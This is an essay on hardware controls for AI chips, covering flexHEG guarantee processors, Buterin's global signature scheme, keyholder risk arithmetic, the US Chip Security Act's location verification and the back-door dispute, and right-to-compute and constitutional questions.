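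This is a good argument for choosing flexHEGs over cruder monitoring. It is less convincing as a reason to think they would add little power, because what a government does depends partly on how much effort and money it takes. Monitoring through cloud companies takes staff and cooperation, and people can see it and object. Petrie and colleagues themselves say that whoever could set rules on the chips could exert great power with very few resources.

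The comparison with nuclear weapons also fits badly with the rollout they expect. Companies would first adopt the hardware to protect their models from theft, governments would then require it in some foreign data centres under export rules, and an international agreement would come later. The chips would therefore be in place before most governments were convinced of the danger that is supposed to justify them.

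### Every chip or none

In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a control that would be hard to use against one person or company. If there were signs of an approaching catastrophe, it would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to slow AI down. He preferred to start with legal liability for harm, and offered the control as a stronger measure in case liability was not enough.

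Buterin's scheme would put a trusted chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, which could keep running only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt. The signatures would be the same for every machine in the world, so a laboratory that had angered one of the bodies could copy the week's signatures from anyone else who had them. An issuer of chip-by-chip licences, by contrast, can single out one owner. To stop the bodies from secretly passing signatures to their friends, the hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain.

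The three bodies could still stop everyone, but they would also shut down their own side's data centres, which is a strong reason not to do so lightly. Because a shutdown would affect everyone, the scheme would be useless against a single reckless company. It also depends on control of the firmware, since anyone who could rewrite it could replace the common signature with individual ones. And a government that wanted to punish one laboratory could still seize its machines or cut off its electricity.

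Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip built to run only in approved places could ask a nearby server to confirm its location without identifying itself, so the server's operator could not single it out. They concede that the operator might ignore all anonymous requests.

### Three keys out of five

Both schemes rely on dividing a power among several keyholders. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, any three can act together, and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt during the life of the chips, through bribery, threats or theft of its key. If these events are independent, the chance that exactly three become corrupt is 0.81 per cent. Adding the chances of four (0.045 per cent) and five (0.001 per cent) gives about 0.86 per cent. With a single keyholder the risk would be 10 per cent, so dividing the power makes abuse almost twelve times less likely.

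The five keyholders may not be independent, because a war or a panic about terrorism could put pressure on all of them at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a crisis, each keyholder might have an 80 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in a crisis and a 6.3 per cent chance in normal times, which keeps the overall figure for each at 10 per cent. The chance that at least three are corrupt is then about 4.9 per cent, nearly six times the earlier result. If all five always became corrupt together, it would be 10 per cent, and the extra keys would add no protection. Five agencies of one government would probably be closer to this extreme than five rival states, although rivals may find it hard to agree.

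The risk also depends on whether keyholders must sign an order to stop the chips or keep renewing permission for them to run. If three of the five keys are required, this makes no difference, since three corrupt keyholders can either sign the order or withhold the permission. If any other number is required, it matters a lot. The figures below again assume independence.

| Arrangement with five keyholders | Corrupt keyholders needed to stop the chips | Chance that there are enough | Chance that corrupt keyholders can prevent a justified stop |
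|---|---|---|---|
| Three must sign a stop order | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Three must renew permission | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Four must sign a stop order | 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| Four must renew permission | 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| All five must renew permission | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one can renew permission | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring more signatures protects the hardware's owner if they are needed to stop the hardware, but exposes the owner if they are needed to keep it running. Buterin's scheme needs all three signatures every week, so any one of the three bodies could halt the world's AI hardware by withholding its signature. If each body independently had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one was corrupt would be 27 per cent. Permission can also lapse by accident, because a keyholder has lost its key or its staff are on strike, whereas a stop order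 must be issued deliberately.

Stop orders seem safer for owners, but an owner controls what reaches the chip and can block the order. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider an expiring permission the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, as in the last row of the table. An owner would then lose the use of a chip only if all of those states refused, but a single lenient state could keep a dangerous project running.

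Updates raise the same difficulty. If every state must sign an update, no state can impose a harsh rule alone. But a state that had secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the fix, leaving it the only state free of them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to major powers.

### Privacy without control

A flexHEG rule, like the kill switch in the laboratory's 500 chips, could restrict people without revealing anything about them. Petrie and colleagues describe a possible rule under which a model trained with more than a set amount of computation could never be moved to an ordinary computer. This rule would prevent a laboratory from publishing such a model for others to run on their own machines, even though no official had looked at the laboratory's work.

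Enforcement can give the user more privacy than verification does. If a chip cannot break the rule, the regulator has less need to ask how it has been used. If the chip only proves compliance, its owner can still break the rule or refuse the check, but has to disclose something and may face a penalty for refusing. Someone worried mainly about surveillance might reasonably choose enforcement, while someone worried mainly about being controlled would choose verification. Aarne and Petrie lean towards verification for international agreements, mainly because if one side broke the agreement, the other could respond quickly, and a side that secretly got around the rules would gain less of a head start.

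Buterin argued that the ability to slow AI down would do developers little harm until someone used it. Anyone who thinks of freedom as non-domination would dispute this, since developers would need permission every week, even if it were always granted. But the scheme would reduce arbitrary power in one important respect, because the signatories could not reward obedient users or punish awkward ones. The flexHEG rules would have some of the same advantage if they applied equally to everyone, but most users would have no vote on them. The proposed signatories are mainly states, and a company or university could influence them only through its own government, if that government was a signatory.

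### How close the designs were by 2026

The 2024 report mentioned an effort to build a demonstration unit from ordinary parts for less than $5,000, though the unit was not meant to meet all the security requirements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports flexHEGs, still called them "conceptual hardware modules". In April 2026 Ansari still counted them among the controls without working prototypes. He also noted that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of small security blocks scattered across a chip, but leaves an attacker only one thing to defeat.

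Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the rest of the decade. They thought an outside team could develop a working version for between $10 million and $100 million, probably by modifying the card that connects a chip to its network. If that version fitted easily into existing machines, deployment might take two to four years. They estimated that if chipmakers had to build the mechanism into new chips, it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips displaced ordinary ones at the leading edge of AI.

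Verification could arrive sooner than enforcement because it needs less protection. An inspector checking whether someone has tampered with a chip needs only a seal that shows tampering. Rules that bind the chip's owner in the future require an enclosure that disables the chip before a determined attacker, possibly a state, can get in. Ansari recommends requiring only the seal, an approach he compares to nuclear inspections. The earliest versions would therefore probably give outsiders less control over chips than Dalrymple's original idea, but involve more inspections and disclosure.

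## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over back doors, 2025 to 2026

While engineers were still designing guarantee processors, members of the US Congress took up a much simpler control. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, outlined it in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He wanted rules to track AI chips after export and stop them from starting up without a valid export licence. Nvidia had said it could not track its products after selling them. Foster, who had designed chips, replied that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

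Ten days later, on 15 May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Republican Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a Senate version the week before. The Act included Foster's location check but not his licence.

The sponsors wanted to stop shell companies from smuggling chips to China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that these companies typically import the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them on and disappear. By then the American exporter has a valid licence on file and officials have no reason to look again.

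### What the bill would require

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Cotton introduced it, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every AI chip or AI computer subject to export control before it went abroad. A company with an export licence would have had to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with.

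The bill also ordered a study of further controls, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and ways to change how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illegally. If Commerce judged any of these controls appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years. Cotton's bill contained no kill switch, but a way to change how an illegally acquired chip functions would be very close to one.

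The sponsors revised the text several times. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee added site inspections and company certifications as permitted methods, and an August draft extended Commerce's deadline from 180 days to a year (House Rules Committee, 2025). On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who led the bill in the House, then offered a longer version, dated 28 June 2026, for the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

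| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Exported AI chips and computers under export control | Much the same, but only if designed or marketed for data centres |
| Main requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Within a year, and after a study, a way to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | The same, with inspections, company attestations and signals as examples |
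| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Further controls | Commerce must study workload checks and ways to alter smuggled chips, and must require whatever it finds appropriate | The study names neither; Commerce may require what it finds appropriate |
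| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Nobody may read the Act as directing Commerce to require them |

The June text gives owners several ways to comply. An inspector can visit the approved site and count the chips. A company with headquarters in the United States can attest that all its chips are accounted for, provided it keeps continuous control of them, including during repair and disposal. This attestation is a statement by the company, not the cryptographic kind that a chip produces. A chip can also answer timed signals from a trusted server. An owner who relied on inspections might need no new function in the chip. Inspections would also suit data centres cut off from outside networks.

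But the owner might not get to choose the method. Commerce could require different methods in different regions and from different companies. For example, it might accept a signed statement from an American cloud company in Frankfurt but insist on signals from a neocloud in Malaysia.

The 2025 text required a company to report when it learned that something was wrong. Under the June text, Commerce could also demand a report when a check failed to show that all was well, for example because of a broken network connection. A lack of evidence would therefore count against the owner, although companies would get reasonable time to investigate and make repairs.

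### Does the Act ban kill switches?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaigning arm of an American AI safety organisation, states that the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. The June text doesn't go that far. Its clause covers mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofence restricts a chip outside an approved area.) The clause bars anyone from interpreting the Act as directing Commerce to require these mechanisms, but the Act may still allow Commerce to require them.

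Whether Commerce could require a kill switch would then depend on its other powers. The Act's main requirement is about verification, which a kill switch does not provide. But the later "enhanced" mechanisms could serve compliance with export law in general, the definition of a chip security mechanism is open-ended, and the Act leaves Commerce's existing export powers untouched. The clause gives owners some protection, because a court might well take it as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches. However, the June text has no sentence stating that Commerce "may not require" them, though Congress could have included one.

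### How far the Act had got by December 2026

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Kasanmascheff noted in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House had passed a defence bill without comparable provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers therefore had to decide whether to keep the three measures. The White House had commented on some of the wording but endorsed none of them.

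On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. The next day the journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the three measures had undergone "minimal changes". Before the Act could become law, leaders still had to publish the combined package and both chambers had to pass it, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The June text is therefore a guide to the Act's final wording, but may differ from it in places.

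If the Act became law in December 2026 with the June timetable, Commerce would have to issue its final rule by the end of 2027. It could waive the requirements if foreign chips without such mechanisms were putting American firms at a serious disadvantage, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

The signal method depends on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

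Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If a signal takes 5 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it spent at most 2.5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 500 km if the signal travelled by fibre, and within 750 km whatever it travelled through. A regulator who wants proof should use the larger figure, because a radio link is faster than fibre. In practice the chip will usually be much closer, since cables rarely run straight and computers take time to respond.

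A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply might mean only that the network was busy. No chip in China could answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in under 12 milliseconds, because the city is more than 1,800 km from the nearest Chinese province. A 5-millisecond reply would therefore rule China out. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not, because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. The server there would have to be close enough to the data centre to get an answer in about a millisecond.

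Using several landmarks together gives a better estimate. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that supports the bill, describes a chip exchanging signals with a dozen or more servers and gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles. Half of all estimates are worse than the median, so the method could place a chip near a border in the wrong country, but it would be accurate enough almost everywhere else.

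A small team of software engineers has already demonstrated the method on an Nvidia H100 after a few weeks' work, which shows that existing chips can do it without new hardware. The demonstration is weaker evidence that the method would work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat.

The published cost estimates are low but not quite consistent. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer, also citing IAPS, gives a cost of about $25,000 a year each for a network of 100 to 500 new landmark servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower estimate seems to depend on using far fewer servers, or existing cloud machines like those in the H100 demonstration. Either sum is tiny compared with the value of the smuggling the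 system is meant to police. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024.

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that signals would be the most cost-effective of the Act's options, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. This is plausible, because an inspector has to travel to every site and may need to return, while a server can check a chip every day. But the price of the servers doesn't include the work of handling false alarms. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) expects law-abiding companies to do most of that work while experienced smugglers adapt.

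### Ways to cheat

Hoefer also argues that smugglers could route the signals through other computers or disable them. Routing adds distance, which makes a chip seem further from the landmark than it is. A chip in Shenzhen could pass as one in Malaysia only if a machine in Malaysia produced the signed reply, and the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key or find a flaw in its firmware to do that. Disabling the signals is easy, but the chip then stops replying, and officials know which chip to ask about.

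IAPS considers the method harder to spoof than satellite positioning. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that software offers less protection than tamper-proof hardware would, but thinks it would still deter large projects, because a smuggler would have to disguise many thousands of chips. That argument holds if each chip needs a separate attack, but a flaw in their shared firmware might let a smuggler disguise all of them until Nvidia fixed it.

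Even an imperfect check would give officials more information than they have now. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters that the export control office had "no idea" which chips abroad to investigate. Location checks would let the office set aside chips that had almost certainly not moved and focus on the rest.

### What a rough location reveals about a user

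A location accurate to 100 km reveals almost nothing about a person who uses the chip. Suppose a hospital in Rotterdam rents AI chips in a nearby data centre to analyse scans. A successful check would show that a chip with a certain identity is somewhere in the Netherlands or Belgium, but not that a hospital is using it, what the scans contain or which patients they came from.

The same vagueness limits what officials can do with the result. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group that opposed the 2025 bill, gives the example of a chip in Singapore. The chip could belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or a Chinese shell company could be using it to train a model, and its location would be the same in both cases. A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad without moving any chip. Kasanmascheff reports that Commerce responded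 on 19 November 2026 with a rule requiring licences for certain overseas data centres that serve companies headquartered in China. Enforcing the rule means finding out who the customers are. If more smugglers switch to renting, location checks will become less useful, and the case for collecting information that does affect privacy will become stronger.

The Act already goes somewhat beyond location, since both versions let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip with its location and "current end-user". The 2025 text would have required only licence holders to supply this information. The June text extends the requirement to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, one of the few ways in which it is broader than the earlier version. The end-user would normally be the company running the data centre, not the people who rent from it. Even so,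 a register of who owns AI chips worldwide would reveal much more than any single signal.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund plays this down, saying that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about credible signs of diversion or tampering, with no live feed to any agency. That is a sensible way to run the system, and the June text does not require a live feed. But the text also allows Commerce to verify locations itself and to demand what it needs for its record. The group argues more convincingly that a building's approximate location is not very sensitive compared with what data-centre operators already collect. They monitor each chip's power use and temperature, and patterns in power use can reveal when a company is training a model.

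A foreign ministry or an allied army might not want anyone to know that 5,000 AI chips had arrived near one of its bases. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law worries that hackers could extract such information from chips in government and military systems. The June text would not apply the requirements to chips in the United States, but American users could still have the location function if Nvidia put the same firmware into all its chips.

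### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. In its AI Action Plan earlier that month, the White House had recommended exploring location verification. Transformer reports that the proposed American legislation appeared to have fuelled China's concerns.

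A few days later Nvidia published a denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, addressed both to foreign customers who feared that its chips already had hidden controls and to American politicians who might require them. The company wrote that its processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, and that a built-in way to disable them "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

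Nvidia made an exception for software. It argued that functions such as finding or wiping a lost phone are not hardware back doors, because they are optional and the user controls them. The post doesn't mention location verification.

The summons supports the critics' argument that even proposing a control can damage trust in American products. Buyers might turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers if they came to see American chips as instruments of the US government. It is less clear how far this case applies to other countries, since China was the target of the export controls and was already promoting its own chips. A buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf may worry more about getting no chips at all.

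Supporters predict that if officials could verify that chips stayed where they were supposed to be, the United States could safely sell more of them to countries where it now fears smuggling. CNAS had made a similar case for on-chip controls in 2024. The June text asks Commerce to recommend ways to relax export rules for chips with the new mechanisms but does not require it to relax any, so foreign buyers would be subject to the checks but might not get larger shipments.

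The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, focused on feasibility. In July 2025 it and other trade groups asked Congress for a full technical review before any legislation, and in March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answered that the industry opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia itself had conceded that a system sending "limited telemetry", including location, would be technically feasible.

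Huizenga's June text gives the industry much of what it asked for. Commerce would have to study costs and feasibility and consult companies before issuing a rule, and the Act could not be read as requiring physical changes to a chip. But the rule would still be due within a year, and the trade groups had wanted the review to come before the law.

### Where the back-door argument holds

A kill switch is similar enough to a back door for Nvidia's argument to hold. Even if the manufacturer describes it in the manual, it lets someone other than the owner stop the chip, including a thief with the right key. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that people could die if the chip were part of a hospital or a safety system without a backup.

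In a location check, the chip sends out a short signed message. This doesn't let an outsider read the chip's memory or interrupt its work. The owner can see the traffic and block it, though the chip then fails the check. A location check isn't a back door in the ordinary sense, and the comparison with Clipper is poor because Clipper was designed to let police listen to private calls.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has a narrower objection that does apply. Software that answers outside messages may contain mistakes that an attacker might use to get further into the chip. The added risk depends on how the location check is built. A small program that independent experts could inspect would add little risk, while a large, secret one with wide access to the chip could add a lot. Nvidia's data-centre chips can already produce signed attestations on request, and the Center for AI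 Safety Action Fund expects the location check to extend that system through a software update. The June text orders Commerce to consider new vulnerabilities when it assesses enhanced mechanisms, but it gives no similar instruction for the study that precedes the first rule, beyond consulting security experts.

Another worry is that a location check could later become a kill switch. As the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says, the software it describes could not slow or stop a chip, but an update could change that software. If a chip can prove its location to a trusted server, slowing it down outside approved countries would take more code and perhaps no new hardware. Nvidia already signs the firmware for its chips, so it could in principle write such an update today, with or without the Act. The Act would add a government expectation that chips respond to location checks, and an established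 routine for dealing with those that don't.

Nvidia's own exception for "optional software features, controlled by the user", which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes in support of location checks, does not necessarily cover them. A data-centre owner might control the software by installing and running it, but it would be optional only if Commerce also accepted inspections or a statement from the owner. If Commerce allowed only signals, the owner would have to accept them or go without the chips. That requirement would still be far from a kill switch, but the software would no longer be the kind Nvidia had defended.

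### Foster's account of Nvidia and his plan for licences

In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they "never put anything in writing". Bot Mutiny notes that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

Former congressional staff members remember Nvidia's position differently. They told the news outlet Semafor that Nvidia had insisted in 2025 that the tracking provision could not be carried out, would need entirely new technology and would be easy to deceive, according to *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a repost by Freedom Bunker. The staff members are unnamed and Foster supports the bill, so neither account is neutral. But by the end of 2025 Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, which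 makes it hard to maintain that location checks are impossible. A company may still have good reasons to oppose a requirement it can meet, such as the loss of foreign customers' trust.

Foster also said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Under it, advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Democrats were about to take control of the House, so his plan had a better chance of a hearing than in 2025.

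Anyone who expects function creep will see this as confirmation. Before the location check had become law, one of its sponsors was already planning the next control, which Nvidia had warned about. The Act's limits also create demand for that control. Infobae observes that officials could find out that a chip had been diverted but could not switch it off. They could prosecute the exporter or refuse it further licences, but a chip that had reached a laboratory in China would keep working, and each such discovery would make a remote control look more attractive.

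Foster told Reuters in May 2025, before the Act existed, that he wanted both the location check and the licence. Both are meant to enforce export controls, so his plan would be more accurately described as an escalation he announced in advance than as function creep. He has been more open about it than the agencies behind Clipper were about wanting a mandate.

Congress had also moved the other way. It removed Foster's licence before introducing the bill, and Huizenga's revisions took out the study of how to alter smuggled chips and added the clause on kill switches. Foster could not get his licence through a quiet change to the location rule without stretching the Act a long way, and he has proposed a new law, which suggests that he doesn't expect to. He would have to win a public vote in Congress against an industry that can reuse Nvidia's 2025 arguments, which are much stronger against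 a licence than they were against location checks.

The scope of the new bill would also matter. His 2025 plan concerned chips that lacked a proper export licence. If the new licence covered only exported chips, the bill would pursue the Act's aim by harsher means. If it covered every advanced GPU, including those in American data centres, a measure against smuggling would become a general requirement for permission to compute, and Vipra's prediction of function creep would fully come true.

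## The right to compute and the constitutional questions, 2024 to 2026

If Foster's planned licence covered every advanced GPU, American owners would probably challenge it in court. They would have to rely mainly on the US Constitution, since no federal statute gives people a general right to use computers. Some state legislators have tried to create such a right, which they call a "right to compute".

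### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana passed the first right-to-compute law, which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies when a government restricts people's ability to own computing resources or use them for lawful purposes, and so infringes their rights to property and free expression. Any such restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines computing resources to include hardware, software, networks and cryptography, so AI chips qualify.

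The test in Montana's Act is close to strict scrutiny, which American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Governments usually fail it. If Montana required a usage meter in every AI chip in the state to detect fraud, it would have to explain why it could not investigate suspects instead, even though the Act names fraud as a compelling interest. A rule confined to clusters large enough to train a dangerous model would have a better chance of passing the test.

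The Act lists three other compelling interests: risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, harm from deepfakes and similar content, and nuisances from data-centre buildings. It doesn't mention pandemics or other catastrophes, but the list is open-ended, so a court could add them.

The words "lawful purposes" may weaken the Act, because a state lawyer could argue that any use Montana forbids is no longer lawful and therefore not protected. A court would probably resist a reading that left the Act with almost no effect. The legislature declared that Montana's constitution already contains a right to computing, but judges have the final say on what the constitution means. A later legislature could also repeal the Act.

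An earlier version of Montana's bill required "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The final text requires only a risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that favours such laws, still lists a shutdown mechanism among Montana's requirements in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), apparently based on the earlier version.

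The greatest limitation of Montana's Act for hardware controls is that it binds only state and local government, while the main American proposals are federal. The Act disclaims any effect on federal law, which would override it anyway. A private laboratory could invoke the Act if a county demanded a permit for its AI chips, but not if Congress passed Foster's licence or the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Nor could it invoke the Act if Nvidia, a private company, refused to support chips without location software.

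### Attempts in other states

In March 2026 the Mackinac Center counted bills under way in at least three more states: New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina. New Hampshire's went furthest. New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records that a House committee approved it 15 to 0 and the House passed it on 11 March, but the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. The House had already killed a proposed constitutional amendment on the subject in January, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

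An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. South Carolina's bill was in committee in March. Montana's is therefore the only one of the four known to have become law.

In an email reported in Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*, Keith Ammon, who sponsored the New Hampshire bill, compared protecting every combination of a computer's logic gates to protecting the alphabet. In *Right to compute explained*, Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, accept rules against harmful conduct but oppose making researchers and entrepreneurs ask the government for permission before they build or use AI.

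Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* cites critics who warn that large corporations could benefit most, because the laws limit what states and towns can do about AI projects. Montana's law closely follows a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative policy organisation. The laws give a person with one graphics card the same protection as a company with a huge data centre, but the company is much more likely to face a regulation worth fighting and can afford the lawyers.

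### Is training a model speech?

The First Amendment is more useful than Montana's Act for challenging a federal licence requirement, because it restricts the federal government as well as the states. Campaigners against encryption controls used it with some success in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government classed the program as a munition and told him he needed an export licence.

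In 1999 a federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. It held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get a prompt court decision. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein*, though famous, is not precedent.

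Two later appeals rulings are binding in their own regions. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts must take account of what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the judges accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it online. They applied a more lenient test because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Under that test, a restriction can stand if it serves a substantial public interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

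Someone who publishes the source code for training a model has a claim much like Bernstein's. Publishing the finished weights is harder to classify as speech, since no person writes them and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. The case for treating training itself as speech is weaker still, because a company that runs a training job on 10,000 chips has not yet communicated anything.

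The First Amendment also protects some steps that come before speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The state had exempted each publication's first $100,000 of supplies, so only 11 publishers had to pay in 1974, and the Court also objected to singling out so few. A compute threshold also falls on a few large producers, who could argue that they need chips to speak just as newspapers need paper and ink. The government would answer that chips are also used to design drugs and steer cars, and that a threshold based on the number of operations applies regardless of what a model will output.

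A limit on the largest training runs would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, particularly if the government could show a danger to national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States, but upheld the law because China might collect data on about 170 million American users.

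A licence that officials could refuse for any reason would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, at least if it affected publication. In a 1988 case about a mayor's power to permit newspaper racks, the Supreme Court reasoned that unlimited discretion can lead publishers to censor themselves even if the official never abuses it. This reasoning is close to Pettit's objection to unchecked power, although the Court was concerned with the effect on speech. A licence with fixed criteria, a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal would answer much of the objection.

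No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects training a model, and courts have only begun to consider whether it protects a model's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Courts also have not settled whether the government may force a chipmaker to write firmware for a control. Apple argued in 2016 that an order to write software to unlock a terrorist's iPhone compelled it to speak, but the FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case.

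### Location and usage records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search private papers. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people generally lose this protection for information they give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. A chipmaker's list of where its chips are, or a cloud company's list of who rents them, looks much like these records.

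*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone location records. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of a suspect's records without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search, because people carry phones almost everywhere and the records gave a detailed history of the suspect's movements. The majority called its decision narrow and left the older cases in place.

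Chip location records would not easily fit this exception. Carpenter's phone records placed him within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, whereas a location check on a chip can be off by 60 miles or more. Tracking a data-centre chip also doesn't reveal a person's movements.

A log of what a customer computed is more like the phone location records in *Carpenter*, because it could reveal a person's activities in detail over months. The case for protecting the prompts themselves is stronger. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant to read the emails a provider stores for its customers, and a conversation with a chatbot can be just as private. No court seems to have ruled on usage records from AI chips, and a judge could reasonably protect a detailed log as private while treating a total count of operations like an ordinary bank record.

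A cloud company has rights of its own. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep guest records and show them to police on demand, and hoteliers who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotels could not get a neutral review of a demand before facing a penalty. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records. Following *Patel*, a cloud company could ask for a similar review if an agency demanded its customer list, but it could also hand the list over, and *Patel* gives customers no right to stop it.

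The *Patel* rule has an exception for industries with such a history of close regulation that their owners can expect little privacy. The Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. If judges added AI data centres, inspectors might be able to demand records without prior review. Whether the government could require regular bulk reporting is less certain. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a law that would have required Airbnb and a competitor to send the city monthly data on their hosts.

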